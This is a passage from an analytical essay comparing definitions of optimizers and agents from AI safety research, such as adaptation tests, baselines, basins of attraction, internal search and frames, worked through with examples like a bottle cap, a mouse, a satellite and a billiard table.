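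The creation process may also be over. If the engineer who designed a bottle cap is dead, we can't test how they would respond to a new bottle neck, so we have to judge what they would have done. Kenton and colleagues allow thought experiments of this kind, but the verdict on an object then depends on its history. The rock and the plumber together are an agent if the plumber chose the rock because it fitted the pipe, but not if the current carried it there, although the rock and the pipe are the same in both cases.

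Including more people raises another problem, because the procedure can't separate agents that share a goal. If a person and a robot are both trying to satisfy the person's preferences, it attributes all their decisions to one agent. It would probably also treat the engineers who worked on a cap as one agent. That is a problem if we want to know who made the cap, but not if we only want to know whether anyone did.

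### How much the system may find out

The test concerns what a system would do if it knew that its effects had changed, so the result depends on how we inform it. We can tell a person, but a mouse has to learn from experience, and we can estimate how much it needs.

Suppose the mouse starts out thinking that q = 0.9 and q = 0.1 are equally likely, and keeps going right. Going right succeeds 70% of the time in one case and 30% in the other, so each failure multiplies the odds that the cheese has moved by 7/3, and each success divides them by 7/3. When failures outnumber successes by four, the odds are about 30 to 1 that the cheese has moved. If it has, reaching that point takes ten trips on average. If the mouse switches only then, an experimenter who allowed three trips would see no change and would put an excellent mouse in the same class as the rock.

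Counting too many interventions as informing the object is as bad as counting too few. If rewiring counts, an electrician can "inform" a thermostat that its heater now cools, and the thermostat becomes an agent. Retraining a neural network is a borderline case, somewhere between informing it and rebuilding it.

It seems best to report how the system was informed that its effects had changed along with the result, for example that the mouse adapts within ten trips by looking for cheese. Kenton and colleagues' method already assumes that the modeller has specified how to change and measure each mechanism. The drawback of reporting results this way is that we can no longer call a system an "agent" without qualification.

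### Frozen but capable

The most serious objection concerns trained systems, which were the reason for wanting a definition. The network that learned to reach red doors in mazes now heads for red objects in mazes with blue doors. Once frozen, it fails the test and doesn't count as an agent. If we include its training process, it passes, because rewarding something else would have produced a different network. But the test then identifies the goal that training rewarded, so it finds an agent whose goal is to reach doors. Neither analysis identifies the pursuit of red objects, which is what would worry an engineer.

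The test also excludes systems that clearly plan. If the rules of Sokoban changed so that the player could pull boxes, the frozen Sokoban network would presumably keep planning as if boxes could only be pushed. The noughts and crosses search program fails too, because someone has to change its code when the rules change. A definition based on internal search includes both systems.

One reply is to question what counts as adapting. A mouse's frozen policy might be "go left if the cheese smells as if it is on the left". Abel and colleagues point out that we can call this policy adaptive, because its output changes with its input, or not adaptive, because it always does the same thing with the same input. But if any change in output counted as adapting, a thermostat or a doorbell would be adaptive on its own.

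A better reply is that some frozen systems can learn about changes through their ordinary inputs. A language model with fixed weights can read a note saying that the delete command now only archives files, and then use the command differently. If reading the note counts as being informed of the change, the model may be an agent even without its training process, and the goals that the test finds would be the model's own. This version of the test would be useful to Filan's engineer, but only after the engineer had run the system. It would still exclude a frozen maze network that cannot receive such information.

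MacDermott and colleagues' score doesn't have this problem, because it depends on how well a goal predicts what the policy does, not on whether the policy would change. But it can rate a bottle cap as highly as a perfect mouse, a mistake the adaptation test avoids.

### What adapting requires

Richens and Everitt (2024) adopt the same view of agents in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. They prove that, for almost all decision tasks of a certain kind, any agent that adapts well to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, meaning a model of what affects what and how strongly.

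The proof reconstructs the model from the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a walker loses 1 point for carrying an umbrella and 4 for getting wet, so carrying one is worthwhile if the chance of rain is above 25%. We tell the walker that a machine will make it rain on some fraction of days, chosen at random, in addition to the ordinary weather, and we raise that fraction until the walker starts to carry an umbrella. If this happens at one day in six, the ordinary chance of rain must be 10%, because 1/6 + 5/6 × 10% is 25%. An observer who knows only the penalties and the walker's choices can therefore work out what the walker knows about the weather. Richens and Everitt show that enough of these changes reveal the whole causal structure that matters to the goal. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and its errors grow in proportion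 to the shortfall.

This connects the adaptation test to definitions based on internal structure. A system that passes the test for only one or two changes, like the mouse, may need to know very little, but one that passes for many has to contain a model of its surroundings, which a rock or a bottle cap doesn't. Such a system doesn't also need to contain a search process.

The result doesn't obviously extend to creation processes. Its simplest form assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred, as the walker does. Natural selection can adapt beavers to a new kind of stream without any prior knowledge of streams, because the less successful beavers die. The theorem also covers only tasks in which the decision doesn't affect the payoff by changing the environment. Taking an umbrella doesn't change the weather, but the mouse's choice changes its position and a dam changes the river,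 so the theorem covers neither of those cases.

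## How the verdict changes with the boundary

A thermostat isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, but a thermostat together with its designers is. Other definitions' verdicts also depend on what we include in the system. We can see how much by keeping one bottle and changing the system boundary around it.

The bottle holds half a litre of water and stands in a sealed room of 30 cubic metres. We can draw the boundary around:

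1. the cap alone;
2. the cap, the bottle and the water inside;
3. all of these and the room, including the water vapour in the air;
4. the same room, but with a cap that lets water molecules in and never out;
5. the room with its ordinary cap, and a person who refills the bottle;
6. the room with its ordinary cap, and the designer and factory that produced the cap, but not the person.

In the table, "yes" means that the definition counts whatever is inside the boundary as an optimizer, optimizing system or agent, whichever term it defines. The goal is always to have water in this bottle.

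| Inside the boundary | Beats a baseline | Best predicted by a goal | Many starts, few ends | Feedback | Internal search | Adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Cap, bottle, water | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| With the room | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Room, one-way cap | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Room and person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
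| Room, designer, factory | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

### Why the answers differ

The comparison with a baseline gives "yes" for every boundary, but for different reasons. When the boundary contains only the cap, we can remove the cap and watch the water escape, which gave the cap 10 bits. When it also contains the bottle and the water, removing everything inside leaves nothing to watch, so we have to compare the bottle with a random arrangement instead. If we scattered the water molecules at random through the room, each would have a 1 in 60,000 chance of landing in the bottle, which is 15.9 bits. Half a litre contains about 1.7 × 10²⁵ molecules, so the total is about 2.7 × 10²⁶ bits. A puddle of the same volume would score as much for remaining a puddle, so we learn almost nothing about the cap from this "yes".

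Widening the boundary can also fix the comparison with the baseline. The Go player in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* seemed to be optimizing for a loss, because a champion was ready to take over. If we draw the boundary around both of them, the baseline has neither. Suppose random moves win 1 game in 1,000. A win then scores 10 bits, and a player who wins 70% of games averages 7 bits in favour of winning. A foil seal and a bottle cap can share a score in the same way. But we have to know about the champion to draw this boundary, and the score belongs to the pair, although only one of them is playing.

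Adding the person is the only change that turns every column to "yes". The easiest way to predict the water level is to assume that the person wants the bottle full, since this also predicts that they will walk to the neighbour's tap when the one in the kitchen is broken. If the bottle can start at any level and always ends within 10 millilitres of full, the range of levels shrinks by a factor of 50, or 5.6 bits. The person looks at the level, can compare ways of refilling the bottle, and would change the routine if it stopped working.

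A float valve connected to the mains would also keep the bottle full, using feedback and starting from any level. But it doesn't search, and it doesn't adapt unless the system includes its maker. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which bases its definition of agency on Kenton and colleagues', records no adaptation for a heating and cooling system that follows fixed temperature thresholds.

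Three columns return to "no" because the designer and the factory do nothing about a drop that has already spilled from this bottle, and the cap's shape is enough to predict where the water will be. If the goal were to keep the company's bottles in general from leaking, these columns would probably be "yes", because the company could notice leaks and change later caps. The search and adaptation columns are "yes" even for this bottle, because the designer compared lids and would have chosen a different one for a different neck.

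### When a group is an agent

In the adaptation column, "no" changes to "yes" only when the boundary includes someone who adapts. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) asked more generally when we can treat a group of agents as a single agent. They call a group a collective agent if viewing its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does.

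To exclude trivial goals, Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if it behaves differently under at least two settings of the mechanisms around it. A cap that behaves the same whatever the neck is like is at most a trivial agent. They also prove that non-trivial agency can't first appear when we move to a more abstract description. This suggests that if the cap, the bottle and the room aren't agents separately, describing them as one object won't produce an agent.

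Grouping parts into one agent can still change the goal. In an "actor-critic" learning system, the critic learns to predict how much reward each action will earn, and the actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. The actor's goal is a good rating and the critic's is an accurate prediction, so neither is maximizing the reward. Kenton and colleagues drew the two as a single agent that does maximize the reward, but didn't argue for this choice. Jørgensen and colleagues justify it by showing that the simpler model faithfully represents the detailed one.

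A drinks company might have an engineer who designs bottle caps to pass a leak test and a laboratory that tries to make the test accurate. Anyone who drew a boundary around the laboratory alone would conclude that the goal was accurate measurement.

### The cap that lets water in

The one-way cap comes from a critique that a commenter posted under Flint's essay on behalf of a colleague. The colleague argued that the essay gives no rule for choosing the basin of attraction.

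Flint had taken both the basin and the target set to be the arrangements with the water inside the bottle. The colleague saw no need for this and tried a basin that includes water elsewhere in the room. With the special cap, molecules in the air bounce around until they pass through it into the bottle, and then they can't get out. The room therefore moves from many possible arrangements to a few, a reduction of 15.9 bits for each molecule that could have started anywhere.

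The colleague objects that Flint's description would have classified even the special cap as a non-optimizer, because it considered only water already inside the bottle, and both caps have the same effect on that water. Widening the basin to include water molecules in the air makes the bottle with the special cap an optimizing system, although the bottle behaves as before. An ordinary cap is a non-optimizer with either basin, because a molecule that starts in the air never gets into the bottle.

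The critique suggests always stating a basin larger than the target set, then judging from the system's behaviour whether it optimizes. Dynamical systems theory has a stricter rule. The basin is the set of all states from which the system ends up in its target set, so we can't choose a smaller one. By this rule, the basin is the whole room for the special cap and the inside of the bottle for the ordinary one. We still have to decide to include the room, because otherwise there are no molecules outside the bottle whose paths could distinguish the two caps.

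No passive cap could do this to water vapour at a uniform temperature, because collecting vapour in the bottle without using energy would violate the second law of thermodynamics. A working version would need a power supply. But a lobster pot shows that the example doesn't depend on impossible materials. Its entrance is easy to find from outside and hard to find from inside, and the lobsters supply the energy. Flint similarly told another reader that a container built to evaporate water from anywhere inside it and condense it in the middle would be an optimizing system.

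The colleague also objected to Flint's requirement that the target set be small compared with the basin. The colleague would count any system that moves from a larger set of states to a smaller one, however slight the difference, and would call a universe that has drawn nearly everything into its target a strong optimizer. An ordinary cap still would not count, because its basin and target set are the same.

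### A satellite and a billiard table

Besides the billiard table, Flint gave a satellite as an example of a system that doesn't optimize, because it stays in its new orbit after a nudge. The critique finds an optimizing system in both by changing what counts as part of the system and what counts as a disturbance.

Thin air gradually slows a satellite until it falls. If the target is scorched wreckage on the ground, the satellite moves towards it like the ball in the valley. Many satellites have thrusters that hold them in a chosen orbit.

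| Target | Part of the system | Disturbance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting orbit | Satellite and gravity | A nudge | Not optimizing |
| Starting orbit | Satellite, gravity, thrusters | Air drag | Optimizing |
| Heap on the ground | Satellite, gravity, air drag | Thrusters | Optimizing |

For the billiard table, the colleague imagines removing friction and making every collision perfectly elastic. Each ball then keeps moving until it falls into a pocket, where it stays. A ball could get caught in a repeating path, in which case the colleague would have a robot move it. The table therefore tends towards having all the balls in the pockets, and friction is a disturbance that usually stops them before they get there. If friction is instead part of the system, the balls can stop anywhere, so the table isn't an optimizing system.

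The critique points out that Flint requires a system only to tend towards its target, not to reach it, so an optimizing system might never optimize anything. This is a fair reading of the wording, but it makes the definition far too broad. We could equally treat the bottle cap as a disturbance that keeps the water from evaporating, as it tends to do. The capped bottle would then be an optimizing system with an empty bottle as its target, even if the cap kept the water in for years.

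One way to avoid this is to restrict disturbances to single changes to the system's state, after which it continues under the same rules. Flint's main examples are of this kind, such as overwriting a number or removing a wall at night. Friction and air drag act all the time, so they belong to the rules. The billiard table is then not an optimizing system for the target of balls in pockets, and a low satellite without thrusters is an optimizing system whose target is a heap on the ground. Adding thrusters changes the result, but so does adding a robot to the ball's valley.

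The restriction has a drawback, because control theory counts a steady push as a disturbance, and resisting such pushes is much of what a controller does. A satellite's thrusters would count as optimizing when they correct an occasional nudge, but not when they resist drag. It may be better to allow lasting disturbances but require the system to reach its target while they continue. This also excludes the billiard table, and it counts the thrusters as optimizing for as long as their fuel lasts.

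### Variables that do nothing

The boundary can also include things unrelated to the water, such as the dummy variables that Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, used to show how easily a system's score rises. Suppose a small circuit in the room keeps setting a 64-bit number to zero. The capped bottle alone scores 0 bits on Flint's measure, but the bottle and the circuit together score 64 bits for "water inside and number at zero", none of which come from the cap.

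Gleave's fix of choosing the simplest adequate set of variables seems to work for the circuit. The number and the water don't affect each other, so a description of the water is shorter without the number. We can also score the two separately, so that the 64 bits count only toward the number.

To limit disagreements about what is simple, Gleave wanted a guarantee that two observers' scores would stay within a constant factor of each other, but thought this might be impossible. The guarantee would resemble a known result about Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Switching programming languages changes that length by at most a fixed amount, however long the data.

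Even a guarantee of this kind wouldn't be enough for the capped bottle, where the disagreement is between zero and a nonzero value. It also wouldn't settle whether to include the room. The shortest description of the water in the bottle leaves out the room, but without the room we can't distinguish an ordinary cap from a one-way cap.

Gleave's other idea was to consider how many other optimizing systems have the same target set. Resetting a number to zero is easy and many circuits do it, so this might lower the circuit's score. But counting the possible systems would need its own baseline.

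### Breaking parts to find the optimizer

If the whole room is the system, we might still want to know which part is responsible for the result. Altair's *Draft* identifies the parts whose alteration destroys the result, and we can try this test on the room with and without the person.

| Change | Room with the capped bottle | Room with the person as well |
|---|---|---|
| Stir the air | Water stays in | Water stays in |
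| Make a hole in the cap | Water gets out | Person fits a new cap |
| Make a hole in the bottle | Water gets out | Person fetches a new bottle |
| Take the person away | (no person) | Nobody refills the bottle |

Without the person, the test identifies the whole container, or just the cap if we take the bottle for granted, as people usually do when they talk about caps. With the person in the room, holes in the cap and the bottle no longer matter much, and the test identifies the person instead. The cap is the same in both cases, but it is responsible for the result only when nobody is there to replace it.

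One difficulty Altair recognizes is that changes outside the optimizer can destroy the result. In the Game of Life, switching on some distant cells could create a moving pattern that hits the optimizer like an asteroid. Altair wouldn't call those cells part of the optimizer, but does call the absence of asteroids a precondition for its success. Altair hopes that changing cells one at a time will avoid most of these cases, since a single cell rarely makes an asteroid. In our room, however, a single action could have the same effect, such as moving a heavy jar to the edge of the shelf above the bottle.

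An intact cap could also be a precondition. The test shows that the water staying in the bottle depends on the cap, which the comparison with a baseline had already shown. It doesn't show whether the cap is the optimizer or only something the optimizer needs.

The other difficulty is that an optimizer may not be in any one place. If somebody destroyed any single square mile of the Earth's surface, living things would eventually fill it again. Altair concludes that evolution is a non-localized optimizer. Two housemates who both refill the bottle cause the same problem on a smaller scale, because the bottle stays full whichever one we remove. Altair suggests a binary search, in which we disable half of a system, check whether the result survives and then examine the half that matters. But if each half contains one housemate, neither half seems to matter. We would have to disable combinations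 of parts, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of parts.

The method finds weak optimizers more easily than strong ones, because a strong one is more likely to have backups and to guard itself against damage.

### Dropping the question

As with the liver, Flint drops the question of which part optimizes. Flint compares it to asking whether a car's fuel pump is the true engine of locomotion, since the car won't run without it.

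A tree is the best case for this answer. A tree sealed in a plot with soil and air grows towards full size even after somebody cuts off a branch. Natural selection is a poor candidate for the optimizer because it explains how the seed came to exist, not what makes this tree grow. The DNA is a poor candidate too, because nearly every cell has a copy, damaging a few copies hardly matters, and a strand of DNA does nothing without the cell around it. Altair's test would probably find no single responsible part, and Flint can explain why.

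This also settles the argument about the cap and its designer. The room with the person is an optimizing system and the room with the ordinary cap isn't, and we can say so without choosing which part of either room is the optimizer.

One reader of the essay thought we could find the parts by measuring individuality, which compares how well a part's present state predicts its next state with how well its surroundings predict it. A robot stands out as an individual because the state of its atoms predicts their next state well, while the rest of the room predicts it poorly. A rigid bottle cap also passes this test easily, as does a rock. The measure may be useful for finding objects, but we would need something else to find the optimizers among them.

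The drawback of Flint's answer is that engineers sometimes need to know which part of a system is optimizing. Filan wanted to know whether a particular neural network was optimizing, and an engineer who learns that "the network, the computer and its users together form an optimizing system" still doesn't know what to inspect or switch off. Flint accepts that the word "optimizer" remains useful for designing intelligent systems, and denies only that "is X an optimizer?" always has an answer. We also still have to choose which whole system to study. In the table, the verdict under Flint's definition changes between the room and the room with the person, and the definition gives no way to choose between them.

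### A fact about the mechanism

Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, looks instead at the system's internal workings. The search column shows the advantage of this approach, since its entry is "yes" only when somebody inside the boundary searches, however we state the basin or classify friction. Including the designer in the system changes the entry, but the designer compared lids either way.

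A similar view came up in an online discussion of why people find agency confusing. One participant argued that separate agents exist only in our models, since no physical line divides them. Another replied that this would eliminate all differences. The molecules in a chair are bound to each other far more strongly than to the floor, and far more information flows within a brain than between two people exchanging comments. These differences are matters of degree, but any sufficiently detailed description has to include them. The first participant answered that we can't observe such differences without some model of the world, but that is true of every measurement and doesn't make the difference between a chair and a floor arbitrary.

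The weakness of the mechanical view is that a search is internal only relative to a boundary. Suppose an engineer draws lids at random and passes them to a laboratory, which tests them and keeps the best. A boundary around the company contains a search, but a boundary around the engineer doesn't, because the engineer never compares lids. The laboratory doesn't generate lids, but it does search among those it receives. If one machine measures the leaks and another makes the decision, though, no single part does the whole search. The mechanism is the same wherever we draw the boundary, so there is a fact about how it works but no fact about which part is the optimizer.

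Rajcic and Søgaard accept that looking inside a system avoids some problems of judging it by behaviour, but think that it brings its own. They discuss an experiment by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers to tell from a network's activations whether it had learned from sparse or dense feedback. Xu and Rivera took the networks that learned from sparse feedback to be goal-directed. A classifier like this learns whatever its examples have in common, so the choice of examples takes the place of a definition. It also can't be used on a bottle cap, which has no activations.

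### Relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues accept that the answer depends on choices and conclude that agency is relative. Velocity is similarly relative. A seated train passenger is at rest relative to the seat and moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both descriptions are correct.

One account of agency requires an agent to be a separate individual, be the source of its own actions, have a goal and adapt its behaviour to that goal. A frame is a set of choices about how to apply each of these four conditions. A bottle cap can pass or fail depending on these choices.

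| Choice | Frame that favours the cap | Frame that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The cap | The whole bottle |
| Causes considered | The cap's force on the neck | Also the machine that screwed it on |
| Goals that count | Whatever it reliably brings about | Only goals that improve predictions |
| Changes that count as adapting | Pressing back harder when the pressure rises | Only changes learned from results |

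The second row follows one of their examples. A wall knocked over by a wrecking ball could be described as acting when it falls, but the energy came from the ball and its operator. A bird flapping its wings is a better candidate for the source of its own action.

The boundary matters in software too. Abel and colleagues cite work by Nan Jiang on a learning program that processes its observations with a neural network. We could draw the agent's boundary around all the layers of the network and the program's random number generator, or around only the last few layers. This choice can change important quantities, including which policy is optimal.

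The best argument for the frame view is that it explains the table without declaring anyone mistaken. Two people who disagree about the capped bottle may have included different things in their frames, and once they agree on a frame they can work out the answer together. The view also covers disagreements about goals. One reader of Flint's essay suspected that much depends on which target sets seem natural to the observer. What seems natural depends on what the observer has seen before, including things other people built with the same targets in mind.

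However, velocity is useful because physicists can convert it from one frame to another. Anyone who knows the train's speed can convert the passenger's speed relative to the seat into a speed relative to the track. Abel and colleagues have no such rule for agency, and they say they haven't yet given a rigorous definition of a frame or a formal proof of their claim. They argue, for instance, that many systems are adaptive in at least one frame and not adaptive in another, but this doesn't show that the two frames are equally good.

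They also leave open how to choose a frame. They mention the option of preferring the frame that predicts or explains most, in the spirit of Dennett. That would exclude the cap, but it would also bring back the dispute about an engineer who can predict a program from its source code without mentioning goals.

*A Phylogeny of Agents* applies the frame view to an ant colony, which biologists, economists and cognitive scientists each describe as a different kind of agent. A commenter objected that the ants behave the same way however an observer describes them. An economist may talk of price signals, but no ant pays another. The commenter argued that such descriptions can suggest useful questions but can't be true or false. The reply was that economists talk of price signals because their mathematics predicts how the ants coordinate. If so, the descriptions aren't arbitrary, because some will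 predict better than others. Calling a bottle cap an agent would be a poor description by this standard, because it predicts nothing new.

It is harder to choose a boundary when other agents are present. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice that can smell the same cheese and watch each other. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether this is a bluff or a poor sense of smell. A model that treats one mouse as part of the other's surroundings leaves out this reasoning. In a model that treats both as agents, each mouse's best choice depends on the other's, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. A model simple enough to score a mouse may therefore have the wrong boundary for predicting what it does.

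*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) starts with two interacting subsystems chosen by the observer, without assuming that either is an agent. The experimental specification includes the boundary, the scale of observation and the length of time after each intervention. Whether there is agency then depends on how the subsystems influence each other, for example on how lopsided, lasting and selective the influence is.

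Requiring people to state the boundary and the length of the test beforehand is a sensible way to handle the risk that somebody will choose them to get a convenient answer. A company could describe a trained network as non-adaptive because its weights are frozen, and leave out the notes that the network writes to itself and reads the next day. With this requirement, an outsider could object to the missing notes before seeing the result.
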